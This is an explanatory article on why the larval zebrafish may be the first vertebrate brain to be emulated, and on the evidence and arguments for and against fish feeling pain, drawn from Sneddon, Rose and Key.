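# Fish pain and the larval zebrafish as the first vertebrate brain emulation

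## What a larval zebrafish is, and why its brain may be the first vertebrate brain to be emulated

The zebrafish (*Danio rerio*) is a striped freshwater fish from South Asia that grows to a few centimetres long. Laboratories worldwide breed it for research on genetics, development and disease. It is a larva from hatching, about three days after fertilisation, until it becomes a juvenile some weeks later. At five days old, it is about 4 mm long, most of its body is transparent, and its brain is less than a millimetre long.

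It is also the first vertebrate, or animal with a backbone, to have its whole brain mapped down to the synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells signal one another. The *Fish Fire&Wire* project page from Janelia, an American research campus, describes one such map as joint work with Harvard and Google. Maps like this make the larva the likeliest first vertebrate for brain emulation, the building of a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's inner workings. Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether fish feel pain. If they do, a working copy of a fish's brain might be able to suffer, so the argument also matters to people who build such models.

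### The first two weeks

Zebrafish develop so fast that researchers count their age first in hours post-fertilisation (hpf) and then in days (dpf). Laboratories still date their fish by the stages in Kimmel and colleagues' *Stages of Embryonic Development of the Zebrafish* (1995). At 42 hpf, an embryo out of its egg wriggles away from a touch, sometimes for several body lengths, and then falls onto its side. By 60 hpf, it usually comes to rest the right way up.

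Hatching is a poor marker of developmental stage because eggs from a single clutch hatch at different times throughout the third day, and the early hatchers are generally no more developed than their siblings still in the egg. Kimmel and colleagues therefore call every animal an embryo until 72 hours after fertilization and a larva afterwards, whether or not it has hatched. At 72 hours it is 3.5 mm long, its mouth is wide open just in front of its eyes, and it spends most of its time lying still.

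Over the next day or two its swim bladder (the gas-filled organ that keeps a fish afloat) inflates, and the larva begins to swim about and work its jaws. Until now it has lived on yolk, most of which it absorbs over the first five days, according to *Lipid Uptake, Metabolism, and Transport in the Larval Zebrafish*. By then it has a working gut, liver and pancreas. It begins to catch prey and avoid predators between 5 and 7 dpf. Its first prey in the laboratory is often *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism about a fifth of a millimetre long.

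For a few days, a zebrafish larva can find its own food but can still survive without it. Hernandez, Galitan and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Initial Feeding of Zebrafish Larvae Until 8 Days Postfertilization*, gave groups of 44 larvae their first meal on different days. Of those first fed at 5 dpf, 91% were alive at 39 dpf. Waiting until 8 dpf made no difference (93%), but waiting until 9 dpf cut survival to 66%, and in a small pilot every larva that had to wait until day 10 died. This matters because European law begins to protect the animal at independent feeding, when it finds its own food and no longer lives on its yolk.

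In their second week, larvae begin to gather in shoals (at around 9 or 10 dpf) and can eat larger prey such as newly hatched brine shrimp. Pigment also spreads over the head of an ordinary larva and gradually obscures its brain, although strains without the pigment stay transparent for longer.

### Why neuroscientists chose it

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring, and then build a model that fits both. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, treats the larval zebrafish as one of three animals in which all three steps are within reach, along with a nematode worm and the fruit fly.

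Because the larva is transparent, researchers can record its brain activity with a microscope. They breed fish whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium flows into the cell, as it does when a neuron fires. They set the larva's head in a clear gel, sweep a thin sheet of laser light through the brain and photograph it layer by layer. The larva breathes through its skin until about day 15, so it needs neither an anaesthetic nor a paralysing drug. If its tail is left free, the tail beats can steer a projected scene, so the fish "swims" through a virtual world during the recording.

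In 2013 this method recorded about 80,000 neurons at once, or 80 to 90% of the total, roughly once a second. The comparable record in mice is about a million neurons, around 1% of a mouse's brain. But once a second is slow, and calcium signals are about a hundred times slower than the fastest larval neurons, so the recordings blur together separate spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Newer indicators that respond to voltage can pick out single spikes more than 200 times a second, but so far only across a quarter to a third of the brain, and the published data come from one fish.

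The larva's advantage for mapping the wiring is its small size. Researchers have to cut a brain into very thin slices to see individual synapses under an electron microscope, then trace each nerve fibre from one slice to the next. Hildebrand, Cicconet and colleagues (2017), in *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish*, cut a 5.5 dpf larva crosswise into about 18,000 sections, each about 60 nanometres thick, and lost only 244 of them. They imaged the whole brain finely enough to follow the larger, insulated fibres, and imaged selected regions in more detail. Later teams have imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see the synapses throughout.

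The images of one larval zebrafish brain take up about 11 to 15 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. They also estimate that reconstruction cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent larval zebrafish projects, compared with $16,500 for the original worm map. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a brain of 100,000 neurons would cost about $10 million, which is a lot for a laboratory but not for a large scientific programme.

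Brain recordings and wiring maps are most useful when they come from the same animal. Vertebrate nervous systems differ a good deal between individuals, so one fish's recordings do not fit neatly onto another's wiring. Hildebrand and colleagues showed that such matching is possible by finding the same cell nuclei in electron microscope images of a fish's brain and in pictures they had taken of that brain while the fish was alive. Nobody can yet record or map the whole brain of a mouse.

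The usual figure of 100,000 neurons for the larva is approximate. Harvard University counts 187,053 cell bodies in the 7 dpf dataset it released with Google, but that total includes the spinal cord and the ganglia (clusters of nerve cells outside the brain). An adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons, a hundred times as many as the larva.

The animal has drawbacks too. The larval brain changes so quickly that fish a few hours apart in age can differ in anatomy, which makes it hard to combine data from several fish. The larval stage is also too short for researchers to stimulate all 100,000 neurons one after another and see what each does. Another small vertebrate might have served, such as *Danionella*, a tiny fish that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, but the tools, the fish strains and now the wiring maps exist for zebrafish.

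### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Under that definition, a computer model emulates a brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The roadmap calls a model a simulation if it matches the outputs by whatever means.

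Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or fail to find one.

A simulated zebrafish larva could dart away from a hot spot because a programmer wrote a rule for it, whereas an emulated larva would do so because its modelled skin neurons excited modelled hindbrain neurons, which drove modelled motor neurons. These neurons would be connected in the same pattern as those of a real larva imaged under a microscope.

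Brain models differ in how much detail they include. A model can treat each neuron as a single unit with a firing rate, or track the individual channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs, or whether it must also include hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

An emulation needs much more than a connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. The map shows which neurons connect, but electron microscope images give little information about how strong a connection is or which chemical it uses. Modellers have to get those details from other sources or fit them to recordings of the living brain.

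### Nociception and pain

Whether an emulated larva could suffer is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing nociception from pain, which people often confuse. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli and the responses this triggers, whether or not the animal feels anything. Pain is the unpleasant experience that can accompany it. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definitions appear in UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, makes the same distinction and adds that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. In 2020 the association also dropped wording that had tied pain to a person's ability to describe it, so an animal's inability to describe pain does not show that it feels none.

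The clearest human example of nociception without pain is the leg of a person with a complete spinal cord injury. When something burns the sole of a foot, the signal travels up a nerve to the spinal cord, where other neurons pass it to the muscles that bend the hip and knee, and the foot pulls back. The brain has no part in this loop, so the loop still works when an injury cuts the route to the brain. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, points to patients who have no sensation from the leg and still withdraw it. When paralysis is complete, though, the leg takes more than a tenth of a second to react, about twice as long as usual, according to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*.

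Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, tried this with a laser. They aimed short pulses of heat at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, recorded the leg muscles, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 100 after each pulse. More than two thirds of the injured group showed reflexes, and the reflexes were far stronger than the few the researchers saw in the others. The six people whose injuries were complete rated the pulses at zero. (The reflex figures are for the injured group as a whole, so the study does not show how many of those six moved.)

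Three of those six also had chronic nerve pain below the level of the injury, which they scored between 5 and 7 out of 10. They felt this pain in a part of the body where a hot laser caused them no pain. So either of the two can occur without the other, and watching a body react to harm does not reveal which is present.

Sentience is the broader capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Pain is one such experience, and fear or hunger might be others. An animal that felt fear but not pain would still be sentient and could still suffer.

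### The question

Emulation work begins with the nematode *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly, whose adult brain has 130,000 to 140,000. The larval zebrafish comes next, and it is the first of these animals to share our basic body plan. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is technical and does not discuss the ethics of emulation.

An emulation's welfare risk is the chance that running it involves suffering, weighted by how bad that suffering would be. Does this risk jump at the first vertebrate, rise gradually from worm to fly to fish, or stay low until mammals?

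Each possibility assumes a different view of what feeling depends on. If it depends on something that all vertebrates have and insects lack, the risk jumps at the larva. If it depends on the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, the risk stays low until someone emulates a mouse. If feeling comes in degrees and grows with the complexity of the brain, the risk rises gradually, but the size of each step depends on how one measures complexity. By neuron count, complexity doesn't increase from the fly to the larva, because the fly has slightly more neurons.

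An emulated larva can be in pain only if fish can feel pain, if a fish can already feel it at five days old, and if the computer model preserves whatever causes pain in the animal. Someone who gave each of these conditions an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the probability of all three at one in eight, which many people would still consider too high to ignore.

There are four main positions on fish pain. Some biologists, including Lynne Sneddon, think fish feel pain, which they infer from changes in body and behaviour much as doctors do with infants who cannot speak. Others, such as Key and John Rose, think fish do not, because they lack the brain structures that feeling requires. A more cautious group thinks the uncertainty is itself a reason to treat fish as though they can suffer. And some, including European lawmakers, protect fish only once they reach a certain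 stage of development.

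## The case that fish feel pain

In the early 2000s Lynne Sneddon, then at the Roslin Institute in Scotland, and two colleagues investigated whether rainbow trout feel pain. Trout cannot report what they feel, so the researchers worked from a list of what an animal in pain should have and do, and checked how much of it applied to trout. Most of the case for fish pain still takes this form. Sneddon and others have since added to the list and tested goldfish, carp and zebrafish.

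### The criteria

Sneddon's team took its original four criteria for pain from the biologist Patrick Bateson. The animal should have the same apparatus as humans for detecting harm. Harm should disturb its behaviour and body. It should learn to avoid the source, and its reactions should be more than simple reflexes.

*Defining and Assessing Animal Pain* (Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues, 2014) sorted 17 criteria for animal pain around two ideas. One is that harm must affect the nervous system, the body and behaviour differently from a harmless event, so a fish must respond differently to acid in its lip than to salt water. Sneddon's slides on the website of Norecopa, a Norwegian body that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, list some of the criteria under this idea: nociceptors (nerve endings that detect harm), pathways from them to the central nervous system, activity in the areas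 that govern motivation and learning, and sensitivity to the body's own opioids.

The other idea is that harm must change what the animal wants. It might learn to prefer a place where it found relief, dose itself with a painkiller, give something up to get one, or do worse at other tasks. These tests of motivation matter most, because pulling away from harm needs no feeling, as the people with complete spinal injuries showed. People will go to some trouble to end pain because it is unpleasant, and an animal that does the same is at least behaving as though its injury bothers it.

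No single criterion settles whether a species feels pain, but Sneddon and colleagues argue that a species that meets the criteria experiences pain "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### Acid and bee venom in trout

Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle reported their first results in *Do fishes have nociceptors?* (2003). They first recorded electrical activity in the trout's trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face to the brain, while applying pressure, heat and acid to the head, and found receptors that fired in response. An anatomist had described nerve endings in fish skin that looked like nociceptors in 1971, but without recordings no one could confirm what they did.

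They then anaesthetised trout and injected their lips with acetic acid, bee venom or salt water. They handled a fourth group without injecting it. Robert Elwood, a Belfast biologist who ran similar experiments on prawns and crabs, reviews the results in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021). Every group breathed faster afterwards, as measured by the beat of the gill covers, but the increase was larger and lasted longer in the acid and venom groups. Every group stopped eating, and the acid and venom groups took longest to start again. Trout in those two groups also rested on the gravel and rocked from side to side on their pectoral fins. The acid group rubbed their lips in the gravel and against the tank walls.

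Elwood was most impressed by the rubbing, because the fish kept it up and aimed it at the injured spot, as people and other mammals do. Elwood defines a reflex as a short reaction unaffected by the animal's other needs, and the rubbing did not look like one. However, the injections did not change how much the trout swam or how often they used a shelter in the tank.

If the trout were in pain, a painkiller should reduce their reactions to the acid. *The evidence for pain in fish* (Sneddon, 2003) compared five groups of trout: acid, acid with morphine, morphine alone, salt water, and handling only. Acid almost doubled the breathing rate, while the controls' rate rose by about 30%. Trout given morphine with the acid still rocked and rubbed, but much less than those given acid alone, and they breathed more slowly.

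A further experiment tested whether the injury distracted trout, which normally avoid unfamiliar objects. In Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle's *Novel Object Test* (2003), trout injected with acid in the lips stayed close to a new object, whereas controls backed off and breathed faster. After morphine, the acid-injected fish avoided the object much as the controls did. This rules out the explanation that morphine reduces rocking and rubbing simply by making fish sluggish, because here it made them more cautious.

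Sneddon's group later tested the same idea in social settings. *Do painful sensations and fear exist in fish?* (Sneddon 2013) describes dominant trout that chased their tank mates much less after an acid injection if they knew the group, but chased as usual among strangers. This suggests that the response to injury is not fixed, since a trout may suspend it when it has a rank to defend.

### What a fish will give up

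Millsopp and Laming (2008) gave goldfish electric shocks in the part of the tank where the fish fed, varying the strength of the shock and how long the fish had gone without food. They counted feeding attempts and measured the time the fish spent in the shock zone, and found that the fish traded off feeding against avoiding shocks. Dunlop, Millsopp and Laming (2006) had earlier shown that goldfish and trout learn to avoid a place where they receive shocks, and that fish also weigh avoiding shocks against staying near a companion. Elwood argues that such a trade-off must come from a decision in the central nervous system, because a reflex would be the same whether or not the fish was hungry.

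Fish also learn to associate a signal with a shock. In *Fish welfare in a changing world*, Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which a light or sound comes just before a shock. After some repetitions, the fish react to the light or sound alone, with behaviour and bodily changes like those the shock produces. The reviewers take this as a sign that fish can anticipate pain.

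The most direct test of motivation is a zebrafish experiment that Sneddon described in 2013, when the study was still a submitted manuscript. Each fish could choose between a chamber with gravel, plants and a live shoal behind a transparent barrier, and a bare, brightly lit one. Once a fish had picked the furnished chamber six times in a row, Sneddon injected it with acid or salt water. Both groups still preferred the furnished chamber. But when Sneddon dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare chamber, only the acid-injected fish began to spend time there.

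The control group makes this a good design. If the drug had been pleasant in itself, the fish injected with salt water should have moved too. The acid-injected fish accepted a place they disliked to get relief, which is about as close as a fish could come to asking for a painkiller. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment, and a published replication would be worth more than most of the other evidence here.

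### The critics' reply

James Rose, a neuroscientist at the University of Wyoming, wrote a rebuttal of the first trout study soon after it came out. The longer version is *Can fish really feel pain?* (2014), by Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues, whose seven authors include fisheries biologists and a psychologist. Some of their objections are about what the criteria can prove, and the rest are about whether the experiments worked.

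Critics argue that a response being "more than a simple reflex" is far too weak a criterion for pain. Researchers have removed the whole brain above the midbrain from rats and kept the animals alive. Such a rat struggles against a feeding tube and pushes at it with its paws. When it gets an injection, it cries out, tries to bite the syringe and licks the sore spot. Most neuroscientists would not say that it consciously feels pain. Learning to avoid a shock doesn't establish conscious pain either, since mammals without a cortex can do it, and so can fish without a forebrain. On this view, rubbing its lips for an hour does not show that a trout feels pain, because a rat with most of its brain missing could do as much.

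This is a strong objection to the first trout study, particularly to the lip-rubbing, but it is weaker against the trade-offs. Struggling, licking and learning to avoid a shock are simpler than leaving a comfortable chamber to reach a painkiller. Rose and colleagues answer this by discussing a similar test, in which rats leave a dark box for a bright one to escape a hot floor. They accept that the test measures how strongly the animal is driven to get away, but deny that it implies consciousness.

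In *A critique of the paper*, Rose estimated that the dose injected into the trout was equivalent to 100 millilitres in a person's lip. Afterwards, the trout swam as usual, did not hide, and were eating again in under three hours. Trout that had only been handled, or had received salt water, took an hour and 20 minutes on average. Rose doubted that many people would be ready to eat so soon after an injection of that size.

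The injection volume cannot explain the difference between acid and salt water, because both groups received the same kind of injection. It does suggest that a needle and a lipful of salt water bother a trout no more than handling does, which makes these experiments harder to use as an argument against angling. Rose also noticed an inconsistency in how Sneddon's team explained the results. They wrote that the trout stopped eating to protect a sore mouth, but also that the trout rubbed that mouth on gravel to soothe it. If rubbing soothes, the venom-injected trout should have rubbed too.

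The change in breathing rate may have a simpler explanation. Acid injected into the mouth can leak, and a fish draws water through its mouth and over its gills, so Rose and colleagues suspect that the acid irritated the gills. They proposed adding a fluorescent dye to the injection to test this. In another study, acid-injected trout responded less to the scent of injured trout, a sign of a predator nearby, but acid near the nostrils could also have masked the smell.

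Newby and Stevens (2008) tried to replicate the acid experiment with the same species, water temperature, tank size and food. Their trout breathed faster, as Sneddon's had, but did not rock or rub, and ate when first offered food, 15 minutes after the injection. But Newby and Stevens restrained their fish without an anaesthetic, whereas Sneddon's had just come round from one, which might well have made them rock. Newby and Stevens also used 5% acid, where Sneddon's team had used 0.1%. Sneddon replied that acid this strong would have destroyed the nerve endings that would normally detect it.

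Rose and colleagues point out that Sneddon's own group had used 2% acid in trout and 5% in zebrafish. Later zebrafish work makes the reply harder to defend, because fish that received 10% acid were more disturbed than those that received 1%, though trout could differ. But the replications do not all go against Sneddon. Newby, Stevens and others later injected 0.7% acid into the cheeks of goldfish, and every fish rubbed against the tank wall for more than an hour. Morphine in the water changed how much they rubbed. Stevens also co-wrote the 2014 critique, so this result comes from a sceptic.

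Other species fall in between. Two out of five carp rubbed their lips, and Sneddon's group concluded that carp are tough. Elwood acknowledges that cod with acid in their lips did not direct any behaviour at the site. Rocking and rubbing therefore seem specific to certain species and conditions rather than a general sign of pain in fish. Each exception is easy to explain afterwards, which is what Rose and colleagues complain about.

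The morphine dose in the 2003 paper works out at 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while the usual dose for a small mammal is 2. When critics queried it, Sneddon said the figure was a misprint for 300, which would still kill a mammal. A separate study of salmon found that little injected morphine reached the brain or spinal cord. These objections are now much weaker, because 2.5 milligrams per kilogram was enough to stop acid from affecting how far adult zebrafish swam.

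The main problem is where the drugs act, rather than the dose. Morphine damps signals of harm low down in the nervous system as well as in the brain, and lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, stops nerves from carrying them. So when either drug returns a fish's behaviour to normal, the abnormal behaviour must have depended on signals of harm, but this does not show that the fish felt anything. It does rule out some other explanations, such as general illness or a reaction to being handled. The painkillers have also not worked consistently. In *The efficacy of three types of analgesic drugs in reducing pain*, Mehers, Oulton and colleagues (2011) tested three of them in trout and found that lidocaine reversed the changes within half an hour, while the opioid buprenorphine had no effect. The critics add that acid delayed feeding in only two of the five fish in one group.

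When someone hits a thumb with a hammer, fast, thinly insulated A-delta nerve fibres carry the instant sting, and slow, uninsulated C fibres carry the deep ache that follows. Most of what people mean by suffering from an injury comes with the ache. C fibres make up 83% of the fibres in the human sural nerve, which serves the skin of the calf and foot, compared with about 4% in the trout's trigeminal nerve and about 5% in the tail nerves of carp. Several rays have almost no uninsulated fibres. Some people are born insensitive to pain even though 24 to 28% of their sensory fibres are C fibres and they have a normal number of A-delta fibres.

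Sneddon has acknowledged that trout have few C fibres. Rose and colleagues think fish are built to notice an injury fast, get away and forget it, which may be sensible for an animal that lives among predators. But a brief sting is still a pain. Taken at face value, the fibre counts suggest that a fish's pain would be short and mild, and don't rule it out. As evidence, the counts would be more convincing if fish always recovered quickly, but some do not.

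In *Pain in fish*, Rose (2016) asks the sceptics' most intuitive question: "if fish can feel pain, why don't they act like it?" Researchers put tracking tags the size of a rice grain in the bellies of trout, gave them half an hour to wake up, then offered them food, and the trout ate within five minutes. Goldfish ate normally 15 minutes after skull surgery. Smallmouth bass went back to guarding their nests within minutes of surgery and release. One hammerhead shark had 96 stingray barbs in its mouth, throat and tongue. On a stretch of the Yellowstone River, anglers caught each cutthroat trout nearly ten times on average in one season.

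Rose and colleagues cite an Australian database of 619,279 tagged fish and 39,034 recaptures. Anglers caught 380 of those fish again on the day of tagging, two of them on the next cast. These same-day recaptures are weak evidence that fish are indifferent to hooks. They make up only about 0.06% of the fish tagged, and we can't tell from the database how many of the others were put off, because a fish that avoids hooks isn't recorded again. Some experimenters have found that hooked fish become harder to catch.

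The critics' evidence from surgery is better, though one of their examples suggests that fish do feel pain. After abdominal surgery, koi given no effective painkiller were less active, stayed lower in the tank and ate less eagerly at several points, while koi given the opioid butorphanol did not show these changes. Most of the untreated koi were still eating within an hour, so checking only whether they ate would have missed the difference.

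Rose and colleagues argue at length that behaviour is a poor guide to pain. Wounded soldiers may feel nothing for hours, fighting elk ignore their injuries, and actors can fake agony. If behaviour is such a poor guide, a fish's normal behaviour is also weak evidence that it feels no pain. Stress may hide pain as well. In a 2020 paper on Norecopa's reading list *Pain and suffering in fish*, Thomson and colleagues found that stress stops zebrafish from responding to painful treatment. A hooked fish, or one just back in the river after surgery, is certainly stressed.

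### Adult zebrafish and the FELASA report

Since the 2014 critique, much of the work has moved to adult zebrafish, and researchers usually measure how the fish swim. Injured adults move less, cover less distance and stay near the bottom of the tank. In one study, these changes lasted three days after researchers cut off part of the tail fin, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fish get over an injury in minutes or hours.

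*Pain management in zebrafish*, by Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues (online December 2023, in print 2024), brings this work together. It is the report of a working group of the Federation of European Laboratory Animal Science Associations (FELASA), which issues guidance on the care of laboratory animals. It reproduces a scale based on the complexity of a fish's path through the water. An undisturbed zebrafish swims in an intricate path. A clipped fin or an implanted tag makes the path simpler, and acid in the lip makes it simpler still as the concentration rises from 1% to 10%. Zebrafish that had lidocaine in the water after a fin clip swam much like fish that had only been anaesthetised. So the type of tag that seemed not to trouble Rose's trout does change a zebrafish's behaviour, at least when a computer tracks its path in three dimensions.

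In *Automated monitoring of behaviour in zebrafish after invasive procedures*, Deakin and colleagues took steps to keep expectations from biasing the ratings. Software rated each fish's condition from its movements, and human observers who did not know the treatments rated the videos separately. One observer judged that a fin-clipped fish on lidocaine was free of pain and that another, on a low dose of buprenorphine, was in pain.

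In the FELASA report, Sneddon and colleagues write that fish meet the criteria for pain "beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase should carry less weight than it seems to, because Sneddon was also first author of the 2014 paper that used the same words for the criteria themselves, and the group did not set out to test whether fish feel pain. Its stated remit was practical guidance, and it started from the fact that European law already treats zebrafish as sensitive to pain. The group also argues that zebrafish must feel pain because researchers use them to study it, and they would otherwise be no use as a model. That doesn't follow, because zebrafish could be a good model of nociception without feeling pain.

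The signs are not specific to pain either. Stressed or frightened fish also swim less and sink to the bottom, and Sneddon and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough to identify pain. They advise judging by whether tissue damage is known to have taken place. That is sound practice for a carer deciding whether to give lidocaine, but it isn't evidence that fish feel the damage, because it assumes they do. The group also acknowledges that there were no published studies on clipping less than a fifth of the fin. In addition, a dose of lidocaine that worked when three fish in a tank of six had clipped fins failed when all six did, possibly because the dose was too low for six.

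More recent reviews are confident that fish feel pain but cautious about the data. In *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, Rocha, Félix and colleagues (2025) began with 4,231 papers on painkillers for zebrafish and ended with six that they could compare, all on larvae. They write that fish clearly feel pain, but that the field lacks established indicators of it. Injured fish speed up in some studies and slow down in others.

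The review by Rey Planellas and colleagues has 17 authors, including Steven Cooke, who was also an author of the 2014 critique. They describe the neural and behavioural evidence much as Sneddon does, and conclude that the upper forebrain of fish could play a central part in pain. They also warn that researchers have replicated very few of the studies across species or settings. They say that they looked for consensus and marked their disagreements, so Cooke's signature doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind. Diggles and colleagues published a new case against sentience in fish in 2023.

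Each side also questions the other's motives. Rose and colleagues call the research on fish pain "mission oriented", and Elwood answers that the critics mainly want to protect fishing from new rules. Both accusations could be true without changing the experimental results.

### How far the evidence goes

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Rose and colleagues accept that bony fish have nociceptors, that injury signals probably reach the forebrain, and that many of the reactions are too complex to call reflexes. They object when others report them as saying that fish only have reflexes. On the other side, Sneddon wrote in 2013 that fish probably feel something, perhaps more primitive than what mammals feel, but that a firm conclusion is not possible. Elwood writes that nobody has conclusive proof of pain in any animal.

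In adults of the few fish species that researchers have tested, injury can change behaviour for hours and sometimes days, and painkillers can prevent the change. These fish also weigh injury against hunger and company. The evidence is thinnest for the criterion that matters most, whether fish will give something up for relief. Extending the conclusion to all fish means extrapolating from trout, carp, goldfish and zebrafish to tens of thousands of species, including rays that seem to lack most of the nerve fibres involved.

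Sneddon's side must still assume that these behaviours accompany feeling in fish because they accompany feeling in people. The same assumption also applies to crustaceans. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (2021) applies the 17 criteria to crabs, prawns and their relatives, and finds that they meet all 14 that anyone has tested. One can accept that result or take it as a sign that the criteria are too generous, but it is difficult to accept the criteria for trout and reject them for crabs.

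The critics assume that pain needs a cortex. Rose and colleagues suggest validating a behavioural test of pain by showing that the behaviour depends on the regions of cortex that produce suffering in humans. Fish do not have those regions, so no experiment on a fish could pass. More experiments on trout and zebrafish would therefore not convince Rose, which is reasonable if pain does need a cortex.

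## The case that fish do not feel pain

The fullest argument that pain needs a neocortex (usually shortened to "cortex") comes from Brian Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland who studies how brains develop. Key first made the argument in a philosophy of biology journal in 2014, then again in *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016), published in *Animal Sentience*. The journal also published 43 commentaries on the paper, most of them critical, and three replies from Key.

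### Key's argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The structure of a neural circuit determines what the circuit can do.
2. In people, the feeling of pain arises in the cortex.
3. The cortex can produce feelings because of certain structural features, and no vertebrate can feel pain without those features or something that does the same work.
4. Fish brains have neither.
5. So fish do not feel pain.

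Key supports the first step with examples from across the vertebrates. Fish and people both smell with small round clusters of nerve endings at the front of the brain, and both move with the help of rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. If pain follows the same pattern, a biologist can find the structure that produces it in people and then look for that structure in fish.

For the second step, Key points to parts of the cortex that are active when people are in pain. They include the insula (a deep fold at the side of the brain), the anterior cingulate (a strip on the inner surface of each half), and the primary and secondary touch areas. Heat and pinprick excite different patches of the insula and the secondary touch area. Electrical stimulation of parts of the insula also suggests that it helps tell such sensations apart.

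The third step depends on five features. One is the division of the cortex into areas with different jobs, about 200 in people. More than a dozen handle vision, and they exchange signals in both directions. The return signals seem to matter for awareness. When researchers use magnetic pulses to disturb the signals returning to the first visual area, people become less aware of what they are looking at.

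The cortex also contains maps. Neighbouring patches of skin send signals to neighbouring patches of the touch areas, which helps a person tell a jab in the thumb from a jab in the next finger. Key thinks separate maps for different kinds of stimulus partly explain why a burn feels different from a cut.

The neocortex also has six layers, each with its own mix of cells. Signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive mostly in layer 4, and signals from elsewhere in the cortex arrive in the layers above it. Layers make it easier for growing nerve fibres to connect to the right cells. Mice that lack the gene *Pax6* in the cortex grow disordered layers and have problems much like those of people with only one working copy of the gene.

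Columns of neurons run across the layers. A column in a monkey's touch cortex is about 0.4 mm wide, and all its neurons respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. Each column contains minicolumns of 80 to 100 neurons, which pass signals from layer 4 to the upper layers, down to layer 5 and back up. Key suggests that minicolumns make a signal stand out from background noise. The last feature is the dense local and long-range wiring that joins this activity into what a person experiences as a single event.

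Much of this evidence comes from studies of vision, or of monkeys doing memory and decision tasks, and has little to do with pain. It shows that the cortex works badly when its layers or connections are damaged. But that would be true even if layers had nothing to do with feeling, just as a car with a broken gearbox runs badly even though the gearbox isn't its source of power.

### Why birds count

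The neurons in a bird's pallium sit in clusters rather than in layers like those of the neocortex. Some birds solve problems about as well as monkeys do, and several biologists have taken this as a sign that consciousness doesn't need layers. Key answers that the clusters act like layers. Signals pass between them much as they do between layers of cortex, and column-like units run across them. The bird's pallium also has distinct areas, maps and strong connections. Key concluded in 2014 that birds seem to have the machinery for feeling.

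Key could include birds because step 3 requires an animal to have the five features "or their functionally analogous counterparts". Key (2016), in *Going beyond just-so stories*, the first reply to the commentators, supports this with research on hearing. When a mouse or a monkey calls, motor areas of the cortex send a copy of their command to the hearing areas, which reduces the response to the animal's own voice. Songbirds have a similar pathway in the pallium and use it in learning to sing. Key adds that this does not settle whether a songbird is aware of its song.

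The clause about counterparts makes the condition depend on what a circuit does, not on how it looks under a microscope. This matters for emulation because a computer contains no layers or columns, only numbers that represent neurons and their connections. If the features have to exist in living tissue, no computer model could meet the condition. If the model's parts only have to do the same work, a good model of a mouse's cortex might meet it, while a model of a fish's brain would fail for the same reason the fish does.

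Key has said little about which of these is right. In the first reply, Key mentions existing computer models of the human brain that can see, remember and reason to some extent. Key argues that if we assume these models are not conscious, then complex behaviour does not require consciousness, but gives no argument for that assumption.

### What fish have instead

The pallium of a bony fish has five broad regions and no layers. One of them, the dorsal region, probably shares an evolutionary origin with the neocortex, although anatomists disagree about this. According to Key, visual signals spread diffusely across it instead of going to a set of connected areas with maps of the visual field, and there is no good evidence of small repeated circuits like minicolumns. Key concludes that the fish pallium cannot separate the senses finely enough for each to have a feeling of its own.

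That conclusion is too narrow to support Key's claim. If the pallium blurs the senses together, a fish might be unable to tell a burn from a cut and still find both unpleasant. The maps and minicolumns would explain why human pain is so precise and varied, but an animal could suffer without that variety.

Key also rules out the midbrain and hindbrain as sources of pain, although in some fish they have layers, separate sensory regions and column-like units. He argues that they lack the two-way connections, both local and long-distance, that the cortex uses to combine information. The largest of these structures is the optic tectum, the layered roof of the midbrain, which turns the animal towards things it sees. Key notes that fish still startle after surgeons remove the tectum, so they do not need it to react to a stimulus.

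Key acknowledges that nearly all of this anatomy comes from a few ray-finned species, though the zebrafish is one that anatomists know well.

### Animals without a forebrain

Besides anatomy, Key cites two sets of surgical experiments as evidence that pain occurs in the forebrain and that fish's behavior when harmed doesn't depend on the forebrain.

From the 1960s onwards, researchers removed the telencephalon, the front part of the brain that includes the pallium, from goldfish and tilapia. These fish swam away from a small net as nimbly as intact fish and took about as long to escape electric shocks.

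The researchers also tested whether these fish could learn to leave a chamber when a light warned of a shock. Fish without a forebrain learned this more slowly than intact fish, and some did not learn it at all. Key concludes that fish flee from shocks by reflex, using circuits below the forebrain, and that the forebrain only helps them connect the light with the shock.

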